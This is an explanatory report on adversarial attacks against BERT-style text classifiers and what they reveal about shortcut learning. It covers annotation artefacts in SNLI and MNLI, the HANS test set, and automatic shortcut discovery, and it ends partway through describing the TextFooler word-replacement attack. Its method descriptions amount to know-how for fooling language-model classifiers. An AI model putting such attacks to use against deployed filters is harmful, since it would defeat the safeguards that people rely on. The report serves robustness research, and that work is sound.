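# Adversarial attacks on BERT and what they show about robustness and shortcuts

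## BERT, fine-tuning and adversarial examples

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that researchers at Google published in 2018. People use it mostly to build classifiers, by training it further on labelled texts. These classifiers can mark film reviews as positive or negative, for example, or sort news stories by topic. An adversarial attack on such a classifier is an algorithm that searches for a *perturbation*, a small edit to a text that turns a right answer into a wrong one. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a BERT classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence.

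Many researchers have concluded from such results that BERT relies on surface cues where a reader would rely on meaning. The same concern applies to its relatives RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT. All four are encoders, networks that turn text into lists of numbers instead of writing new text. Here, "BERT-style model" means any encoder trained first to fill in missing words and then to perform a labelled task. Researchers still build and attack BERT-style classifiers. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), for example, covers attacks on a BERT filter for spam text messages.

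### How BERT turns a text into an answer

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 *word pieces*, which are whole words or fragments of words. Common words are single pieces. The tokeniser, the program that prepares the text, splits rarer words into several pieces. For example, it splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less", and marks the second piece to show that it continues a word.

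Each word piece then becomes a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the standard BERT. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors, or embeddings: one for the word piece, one for its position in the sequence, and one for which of two texts it belongs to, since some tasks need a pair. Twelve successive layers then revise the vectors. In each layer, the attention operation mixes some of the other positions' vectors into each vector, in proportions that depend on the vectors themselves. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the vector for "perfect" in "perfect, if you need a nap" can change with the words that come after it. In OpenAI's GPT, which Devlin and colleagues matched in size with the standard BERT, each word could draw only on the words to its left. The standard BERT has 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a larger version has 24 layers and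 340 million parameters.

Pre-training, the first stage, needs text but no labels. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the word pieces at random and trained the model to predict them from the surrounding text. If "hairy" was picked in "my dog is hairy", the model received a blank symbol in its place 80% of the time, a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and the original word the remaining 10%. This mixture reduces the mismatch between pre-training and later use, when the blank symbol never appears. They also trained the model to predict whether one passage followed another in the source.

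Fine-tuning makes a classifier out of the result. Every input opens with a special marker that stands for no word, and the final vector at that position, $C$, serves as a summary of the whole input. Devlin and colleagues multiplied it by a new matrix of weights, $W$, with one row for each label, and passed the scores through a softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

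$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{\top})$$

With two labels, this adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers to the existing 110 million. Training on the labelled examples then adjusts all of them together to raise the probability of the right label. This takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's hardware for machine learning.

During fine-tuning, the label is the only guidance the model gets. The model can lower its training error by using any property of the training texts that helps predict the label, even one that has nothing to do with why the label is correct. A decision rule that uses such an unrelated property is a *shortcut*.

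### The tasks

Researchers often use the same six datasets to study attacks. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, fine-tuned the standard BERT on each dataset. The last column shows the accuracy they measured on ordinary test texts.

| Dataset | Input | Example, with the right answer | Accuracy of BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | A sentence from a film review, about 20 words | "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd": negative | 85.8% |
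| IMDB | A whole film review, about 215 words | "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot": negative | 92.2% |
| Yelp | A review of a restaurant or other business, about 152 words | A complaint about cold food and a rude waiter: negative | 96.1% |
| AG News | Title and description of a news story, about 43 words | A report that a central bank has raised interest rates: business | 94.6% |
| SNLI | Two short scene descriptions | "Two dogs are running through a field"; "There are animals outdoors": entailment | 90.7% |
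| MNLI | Two sentences, from many kinds of text | A speaker mentions having given up smoking; the second sentence denies that the speaker ever smoked: contradiction | 83.9% / 84.1% |

MR comes from *Seeing stars* (Pang and Lee, 2005). Zhang, Zhao and LeCun assembled AG News and the two-way Yelp set in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015). AG News has 30,000 training items for each of four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). In the version of the Yelp set that Jin and colleagues used, reviews with one or two stars count as negative and those with four or five count as positive.

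The last two datasets, SNLI and MNLI, test *natural language inference* (NLI). The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). To build SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph without the photograph and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The workers therefore wrote each hypothesis to fit a label chosen in advance. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, extended the idea to ten genres of written and spoken English and collected 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres have training data (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017),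 so papers often report separate MNLI accuracies for these "matched" genres and for the "mismatched" genres, which the model has not seen in training.

The correct label in NLI is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the SNLI pairs. All five labels matched in only 58% of cases, though at least three matched in 98%. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes her as happy and dressed in a fairy costume. Three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. An attack on a pair like this starts from a label that people already disagree about.

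### From images to text

Adversarial examples got their name in image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. For an image $x$ and a chosen label $l$, they minimised $\lVert r \rVert_2$, the size of the change $r$, subject to $f(x+r) = l$ and to pixel values staying within their valid range. The changes were too small to see. With distortions that averaged about 0.65% of the pixel range, a leading network of the time labelled an assortment of photographs "ostrich". Random noise has no comparable effect. On handwritten digits, the classifier was still right about half the time under noise that made the digits hardly readable, but the much smaller calculated changes made it wrong every time.

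A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a far cheaper method. They computed the gradient of the model's error $J$ with respect to the image, which gives for each pixel the direction that makes the error grow, and moved every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

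Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the right label.

None of this carries over directly to text, because words are discrete. A pixel can be made 1% brighter, but no word is 1% of the way from "film" to "movie", so a gradient does not by itself identify a valid edit. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) add that readers can perceive every change and that one new word can alter the meaning of a whole document. Their attack, on classifiers that predate BERT, replaced words with near-synonyms. In one review, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" and making a few similar swaps changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) identifies sensitivity to tokenisation as another difference between images and text.

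Any two different texts can be told apart, so attackers aim for similar ones. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, from the documentation of the widely available attack library TextAttack, sorts attacks by the kind of similarity they aim for. Some produce text that looks almost the same as the original, usually by adding typing errors, and others produce text that means almost the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where BERT's prediction for the MR sentence in the table changes to positive when "film" becomes "films".

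### The formal definition

Jin and colleagues write the requirement as a pair of conditions. For a classifier $F$, an original text $x$ and an edited text $x'$:

$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon$$

$\mathrm{Sim}$ is a function that scores how alike two texts are, and $\epsilon$ is now the lowest score the attacker will accept.

Neither condition involves the right answer. Attackers partly address this by starting only from texts that the *target model*, the classifier under attack, gets right. Then $F(x)$ is correct, and the new prediction $F(x')$ must be a mistake as long as the right answer is the same for $x'$. Checking that it is the same takes human judgement, but people can't review each of the hundreds of edits an algorithm tries, so the algorithm uses the similarity function instead. Jin and colleagues based theirs on another neural network,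 the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each sentence into a vector; the closer two vectors are in direction, the higher the score.

The substitute can fail even when the score is sensible. Jin and colleagues warn of this with the premise "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis "a kid is running". Changing "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis is a minor edit by most standards, and in a film review it would hardly affect the sentiment. Here it changes the correct answer from entailment to neutral, so a model that changes its prediction accordingly is correct. Requiring strictly the same meaning does not always fix the definition either. In their paper on re-evaluation, Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. "Wherefore" means "why", but swapping one for the other can change the correct label.

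An *adversarial example* is an edited input that the target model gets wrong, although it got the original right and the edit should not have changed the correct answer. The example is *valid* if people judge that its meaning and correct label are unchanged. Researchers disagree about how many published examples are valid. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, argue that the automatic checks let many invalid ones through.

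### What the attacker can see, and how researchers keep score

A *black-box* attack uses only the model's outputs. In the version that Alzantot and colleagues and Jin and colleagues assume, the attacker has no access to the architecture, parameters or training data, but can submit any text and get back the prediction and a confidence score. With the score, the attacker can identify edits worth keeping and building on, such as one that lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 70% without changing the prediction. A *white-box* attack also uses the parameters and gradients, which make it easy to find the words that matter most to a prediction.

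Two of the four measures that recur in this research are *after-attack accuracy*, the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, and *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that change a correct prediction into a wrong one. The TextAttack documentation gives an example using 200 film-review sentences and an older type of classifier. Before the attack, the model classified 157 sentences correctly, or 78.5%. The attack skipped the 43 sentences the model had already misclassified, changed the prediction on 128 of the others and failed on 29. Its success rate was therefore 128/157, or 81.5%, and the after-attack accuracy was 29/200, or 14.5%.

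Now imagine a worse classifier that gets only 100 of the 200 right, and suppose the attack defeats it on 71. The after-attack accuracy is again 29/200, but the success rate has dropped to 71%. The two measures are tied together by the accuracy before the attack:

$$\text{after-attack accuracy} = \text{original accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

A model's accuracy after an attack may be low partly because the model was already inaccurate before it, so a comparison of two models also needs their original accuracy.

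The other two measures describe effort. The *share of words changed* roughly measures how heavy the editing was, but its meaning depends on the length of the text. A tenth of an average IMDB review is more than twenty words, while a tenth of an average SNLI hypothesis is less than one. The *number of queries* counts how many times the attack ran the target model. Against BERT on MR, the attack by Jin and colleagues changed 16.7% of the words on average and needed 166 queries for sentences of about 20 words.

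All four numbers measure changes in predictions, not their causes. For image classifiers, Goodfellow and colleagues took such errors as a sign that the models had not learned the concepts behind the labels. They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural inputs and hollow elsewhere. But their technical explanation of the errors does not require a misleading cue in the training data. If a model adds up $n$ weighted inputs and the weights have average size $m$, then shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction changes the total by $\epsilon m n$, which can be large even for a small $\epsilon$ if $n$ is large enough. For BERT, too, finding an error does not establish its cause. When a small edit changes the model's prediction, what does that reveal about what the model has learned, and when does it reveal a shortcut rather than another weakness or a flaw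 in the test?

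## What a shortcut is, and the test sets that expose one

Researchers define "shortcut" in several ways, and the definition affects what an attack can show. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the word for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no agreed formal definition, and work on robustness sometimes counts any feature that is brittle under attack as a shortcut. Under that definition, any successful attack on BERT would reveal a shortcut, so researchers could not ask whether something else had caused the error.

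In this report, a *spurious feature* is a property of the input that is associated with a label in the training data but does not make the label correct. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, learned by a model, that uses a spurious feature. Suppose that most training reviews that mention a certain director are negative. The director's name is then a spurious feature, because the correct label depends on the review's opinion of the film. A classifier that lowers its score when the name appears is using a shortcut.

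*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts a similar idea in terms of probability, for programs that predict how well an algorithm will perform on a problem. The input $z$ has a core part and a spurious part, and $y$ is the right answer:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}} \quad \text{and} \quad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

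The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Once the core part is known, the spurious part still helps to predict the answer in training but not in deployment. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on where people use the model. If reviewers everywhere dislike the director, the director's name may stay informative, and it would not be spurious under this formula, even though it isn't what makes a review negative.

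To show that a model uses a shortcut, a researcher has to establish that a feature correlates with a label in the data, that the feature does not make the label correct, and that the model uses the feature. Counting how often the feature and the label occur together can establish the correlation. Whether the feature makes the label correct is a judgement about the task, and only an experiment on the model can show that the model uses the feature. *UNMASK* (2026), for instance, measures correlation and use separately for BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI.

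### Clues in the hypotheses of SNLI

The best-known correlations in this research come from the way people wrote SNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each one as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Whether a hypothesis follows from its premise depends on both sentences, so the classifier should have done little better than always guessing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time. It was right 67.0% of the time. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on matched genres and 52.3% on mismatched ones, where guessing the most common label gives about 35%.

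Gururangan and colleagues call the clues behind these scores *annotation artefacts*. To find them, they scored each word by its pointwise mutual information with each label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}$$

The score is high when a word and a label occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. In SNLI, "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" score high for contradiction, the last because a sleeping person is not doing whatever the caption describes. "Cat" does too, probably because the original photographs show so many dogs. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain added detail ("tall", "sad", "because"), and entailed ones tend to contain general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Length is also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have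 7 or fewer.

Some of this probably comes from the instructions. The workers' guidelines used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral one. Workers then wrote many hypotheses on the same pattern. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of shortcuts: the label can generate the feature, a third factor can influence both, or the selection of examples can link them. SNLI's shortcuts come largely from the first source, because the workers knew which label they were writing for.

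Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten NLI datasets with a recurrent network, an older design than BERT's. The network did better than guessing the most common label on six of them and reached 69.0% on SNLI. In the SNLI hypotheses they analysed, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. But a model can score well without the premise and without relying on an artefact. In one of the ten datasets, many hypotheses say that something was sentient. The network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected the same statement about a campaign, and knowing what the words mean is enough to tell these apart. More recently, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applied the test with ELECTRA, a relative of BERT.

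This does not yet show that a model trained on whole pairs uses the clues. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models from before BERT scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap fits that conclusion, but items with misleading wording may also be harder for other reasons. A model that followed only the classifier's clues would also have got almost every hard item wrong, so the best model must have relied largely on something else to score 72.7%.

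### Which correlations are spurious?

"Nobody" and "cat" are easy to call clues. It is harder to say what to make of "amazing", which is more common in positive film reviews for an obvious reason. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding even this correlation is spurious. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated or sarcastic and would not judge a review by that word alone. The information lies in how words combine. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature $x_i$ says anything about the label $y$. With two labels, this means

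$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Gardner and colleagues grant that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately, but they object to treating the resulting accuracy as a measure of understanding.

They also explain why real datasets depart from this ideal. Suppose a person draws examples from a perfectly balanced pool, but whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, throws the example back with probability $r_i$ and draws again. Among the examples with "amazing" that remain, the share of positive ones is

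$$p_b(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2 - r_i}.$$

If the person rejects half of the unwanted cases, two thirds of the reviews with "amazing" come out positive. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, since the expected share stays the same and only becomes easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues test for such a bias with the statistic

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0 (1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $p_0$ is the share expected without bias and $n$ is the number of times the word occurs. SNLI has three labels, so $p_0$ is one third. A word that goes with one label 40% of the time gives a $z$ of 1.4 after 100 occurrences, which could easily be chance, and 14 after 10,000, which could not. By this measure, very ordinary words are artefacts in SNLI: "for" and "to" go with neutral, and "there" and "near" with entailment.

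To see whether models pick up these weak biases, Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned models single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ against the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, a version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, gave entailment 14.7 percentage points more probability for the high-$z$ words than for the low-$z$ words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on a far smaller NLI dataset, the entailment difference was only 2.2 points. As they point out, one-word inputs are very unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

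Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that correlation is a poor guide to what is spurious, and uses a toy example to show that it can mislead in both directions. If 75% of pizza reviews are positive and most sushi reviews are negative, the word "pizza" predicts the label, but swapping "pizza" for "sushi" in a given review doesn't change its sentiment. If half of the positive reviews say "was great" and half "wasn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't great", neither "great" nor the negation predicts the label by itself, but changing either one reverses the sentiment. Real texts are almost never this balanced, so nearly every word will correlate with some label, and finding the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task.

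This seems right to me as a matter of definition, but Gardner and colleagues' test remains useful as a way of finding candidates.

### Irrelevant words and words that are not enough

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two kinds of feature that researchers had been calling spurious. They ask what would happen to the correct label if someone changed the feature and left the rest of the text alone. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that a correct label $y$ would stop being correct if something else took the place of the feature $f$:

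$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y_{-f} \neq y \mid f \text{ present},\ c,\ Y = y\big)$$

Here $c$ is the rest of the text, $Y$ is the text's correct label and $Y_{-f}$ is the correct label after the replacement. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to a text with some other label would make $y$ correct, with $Y_{+f}$ as the correct label after the addition:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y_{+f} = y \mid f \text{ absent},\ c,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

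Both concern the correct label and say nothing about any model's prediction.

A director's name scores low on both, because "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive whoever made the film. Such names can still correlate strongly with a label. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) reports a group of names in IMDB, including Steven Seagal and Uwe Boll, that occurs in 174 training reviews, 95.5% of them negative. A name can also matter in context, as in Joshi and colleagues' example of a review that puts a film on a similar level to "Titanic".

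The word "not" can be necessary for a label without being sufficient for it. Given the premise that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, and removing "not" would change the label. But adding "not" to a hypothesis does not generally produce a contradiction. Similarly, "terrible" usually helps to make a film review negative, but a positive review can describe a terrible war or say that the acting is far from terrible.

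| Feature | Does it bear on the correct label? | What would be a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| A director's name in a review | Normally not | Letting the name change the verdict |
| "Terrible" in a review | Yes, together with its context | Answering "negative" whatever the context |
| "Not" in an NLI hypothesis | Yes, together with the premise | Answering "contradiction" whatever the premise |

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as $1 - \mathrm{PS}$, and they admit that this arguably makes every feature in language spurious to some degree. In practice, different kinds of feature need different tests. A researcher can swap a name for another and check that the prediction stays the same. Swapping "not" for "also" proves little, because a good model should often change its answer too. To test whether a model relies on "not" alone, the researcher has to keep the word and change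 its surroundings so that a different label becomes correct.

### Choosing a warrant without the argument

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) traced a suspiciously good result on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task to cues of this kind. Each item in the task gives a claim, a reason and two candidate *warrants*, assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong warrant, that all other search engines redirect to Google, would support the opposite claim.

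The larger BERT reached 77% in the best of 20 training runs, three points below the average for untrained people. The median run scored 71.2%, and five runs failed to learn, probably because the training set has only 1,210 items. Even so, 77% was surprising for a task that seems to require knowledge about search engines and monopolies.

Niven and Kao measured how much a cue word $k$ could help. For each item $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if exactly one of the two warrants contains the cue, and 0 otherwise. Let $c_i$ be 1 if that warrant is the correct one, and 0 otherwise. The *applicability* of the cue is the number of items where it could guide a choice:

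$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

Its *productivity* is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is correct, and its *coverage* is the share of all $n$ items to which it applies:

$$\pi_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i c_i}{\alpha_k}, \qquad \xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

With two warrants to choose from, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 0.5. The strongest single word was "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64 over the whole dataset. Picking the warrant with "not", and guessing at random when the rule does not apply, would be right about 57% of the time. On the test set alone, productivity falls to 0.52 and the same rule would be right less than 52% of the time, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's score. Niven and Kao describe it as one of many cues, along with "is", "do", "are" and pairs such as "will not".

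Niven and Kao next removed the claim and reason, training and testing BERT on the warrants alone. It still reached 71% in its best run. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. They add these gains to the 71% and conclude that cues account for all of BERT's 77%. The sum is weaker evidence than it looks because it uses the best of many runs. The median was 67.5% with the warrants alone and only 57.4% with the reason added. The 71% is better evidence that BERT used cues, because BERT could not have been reasoning about an argument it had not seen.

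For their last test, they added a second version of every item, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. This was possible because the wrong warrant supports the opposite claim. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Every cue in the warrants then points to the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in the other, so a model that looks only at the warrants picks the same one both times and scores exactly 50%. BERT's best run on this set scored 53%, and its average was 50%.

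Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The mirrored set alone doesn't establish this, because a model that understood the topic but ignored whether the claim was negated would also choose the same warrant in both twins and score 50%. But together with the result from the warrants alone, the drop is strong evidence that cues produced most of the original score. BERT also used these cues with some subtlety, depending on "not" less than the simpler models did on the items that were easy for BERT.

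### HANS and the word-overlap heuristic

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started from a guess about which rules a model might learn, and then built a test set on which those rules fail. The set is called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three rules for predicting entailment:

- The *lexical overlap* heuristic predicts entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. It wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" after "The doctor was paid by the actor".
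- The *subsequence* heuristic predicts entailment when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. It wrongly accepts "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced".
- The *constituent* heuristic predicts entailment when the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. It wrongly accepts "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

Each rule is a special case of the one before it. All three work well on MNLI. Its training data has 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule. The contradicting pairs may not do much to stop a model from learning the overlap rule. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and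 "I care". A model could handle these with a second shortcut about negation and keep the overlap rule.

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates. For example, the template "The $N_1$ P the $N_2$ V" yields the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran", which is paired with the hypothesis "The actor ran". Each of the three heuristics has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template supplies 1,000 examples, for a total of 30,000. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it described something absurd. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a prediction of either neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment.

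They fine-tuned the standard BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%. On HANS its accuracy depended almost entirely on which answer was correct:

| Heuristic | BERT's accuracy when the answer is entailment | BERT's accuracy when the answer is non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Accuracy on all of HANS differs greatly from accuracy on its non-entailment half. The six figures average about 55%, while the three for non-entailment average 12%. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 50% on the whole set and 0% on the non-entailment half. Two papers could therefore report 55% and 12% for the same model, so anyone comparing papers has to check which accuracy each one reports.

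The results also varied within each heuristic. BERT was right 0% of the time on pairs such as the premise "The judge called the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer called the judge", but 39% of the time on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". A model that always followed the overlap rule would have gotten all of these pairs wrong, so BERT had learned something more selective.

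General difficulty would not explain BERT's errors on HANS, because nearly all of them went in one direction. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, well below the 92% that other researchers had measured on MNLI, but their errors were evenly spread, with 75% right on entailment and 77% on non-entailment. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data. BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI did not fall. To check whether it had only memorised the templates, they left some of them out of training. On one left-out type, with pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", accuracy rose from 25% to 97%. On another, where passive premises such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" entail "The tourists supported the authors", accuracy fell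 from 100% to 0%. The only passive premises in that training data had the answer non-entailment, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, treating passive premises as a sign of non-entailment.

### What a named hypothesis adds

HANS supports a more specific conclusion than a list of errors does because it tests predictions made in advance. Researchers could use the overlap heuristic to predict which examples the model would get wrong, which wrong answer it would give and which similar examples it would get right. A model that simply could not interpret the sentences would probably score nearer 50% on both halves. An open search for errors does not test such predictions. When an attack finds that changing "film" to "films" reverses BERT's classification of a review, the error is real, but many explanations fit it, and the search has kept only the edits that worked.

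A targeted test can still exaggerate a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with pairs from MNLI in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. On non-entailment pairs, standard BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on MNLI. RoBERTa-large, a bigger and more thoroughly trained relative, scored 56.2% and 93.6%. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between the test sets to grammar that HANS requires but that is rare in MNLI, such as passives and the effect of "probably". A test that keeps the overlap but changes the correct answer has to introduce something else, and a model can fail because of that addition. The MNLI score may instead understate the shortcut, because cues such as negation may help the model reach the right answer. BERT's reliance on overlap is well supported, but neither score isolates how strong it is.

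### Finding shortcuts without a hypothesis

A test like HANS can only find a shortcut that somebody has thought of. Friedman and colleagues looked for patterns automatically by *grammar induction*, which in their method means learning a probabilistic grammar from the training texts without using the labels. For NLI, a single tree covers both sentences and records which words the hypothesis keeps, replaces, adds or drops. A fragment of such a tree might be "man/woman", where the premise has "man" and the hypothesis has "woman". They then ranked all the fragments by mutual information with the labels and grouped similar ones. Mutual information measures how much knowing whether a fragment is present helps to predict the label.

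The method found both known and new clues. In IMDB, reviewers often state a score in the text, and 96.8% of the training reviews with ratings such as "4/10" or "1/10" are negative. Negative reviews are also almost three times as likely as positive ones to mention the film's length. In SNLI, 91.1% of the pairs that replace the subject with an opposite, such as "man" with "woman", are contradictions.

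These patterns are still only correlations, so Friedman and colleagues checked BERT in two ways. First, they compared its accuracy on test items where a pattern's usual label was correct with its accuracy on items where that label was wrong. On SNLI pairs with opposite verbs, such as "standing" and "sitting", BERT scored 99.4% when the answer was contradiction and 55.6% when it was something else. Across SNLI and a set of paired questions from Quora, accuracy was lower on the exceptions for 17 of the 18 patterns tested. But exceptions may be harder for other reasons, as with the hard items in SNLI.

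They therefore also edited items to add a pattern where its usual label would be wrong. In one item, the premise is that two black dogs are splashing around on a beach, and the edited hypothesis is that the dogs are playing with a white ball. "Black" and "white" are opposites, but they describe different things, so the correct label is neutral. BERT predicted "contradiction" for at least one edit in 71.1% of the 281 groups of such edits. Adding an adjective like "sad" to the subject of a contradiction made it predict "neutral" in 45.6% of groups, and replacing a word with a more general one made it predict "entailment" in 21.8%. A group counts if it contains even one error, so the error rate for single edits may be lower.

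Parsing two sentences together takes so much computation that Friedman and colleagues used only shorter pairs, about 80% of SNLI. A single tree also suits two sentences only when their structures are similar. The grammar doesn't show which patterns are spurious. Replacing "man" with "woman" often does create a contradiction, so a person still has to decide when a model is right to use that pattern.

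## Attacks that replace words

HANS and the grammar search look for patterns a model might have picked up across a whole dataset. In a word-replacement attack, the attacker needs no theory about what the model has learned and just tries different words in a single text until the prediction changes.

### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues designed the TextAttack library around four parts that published attacks have in common:

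- The *goal function* determines whether an attempt has succeeded. Usually any wrong label will do, though an attacker can also aim for a particular one.
- The *transformation* produces candidate edits, such as a list of possible replacements for a word.
- The *constraints* rule out unsuitable candidates, for example words with a different part of speech from the original.
- The *search method* determines which candidates to try, and in what order.

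The search method matters because nobody can try every combination. For a text of $W$ words with $T$ possible replacements each, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, count

$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

altered versions. A 20-word sentence from a film review, with 50 replacements per word, has about $1.4 \times 10^{34}$.

Morris and colleagues sorted 16 published attacks by their components and found that half use the same basic search method. Those eight differ mostly in where they get candidate replacements and how strictly their constraints filter them. A new attack with a higher success rate may therefore search better, or it may just accept replacements that an older attack would have rejected.

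### TextFooler, step by step

The black-box attack that Jin and colleagues ran against BERT is called TextFooler. It first ranks the words of the text by importance, deleting each word in turn and recording how the scores change. Let $F_y(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$, and let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the text without its $i$-th word. If the prediction stays correct after the deletion, the importance of the word is the drop in confidence:

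$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

If the deletion alone changes the prediction to another label $\bar y$, the score also includes the rise in that label's probability:

$$I_i = \big[F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})\big] + \big[F_{\bar y}(x_{\setminus i}) - F_{\bar y}(x)\big]$$

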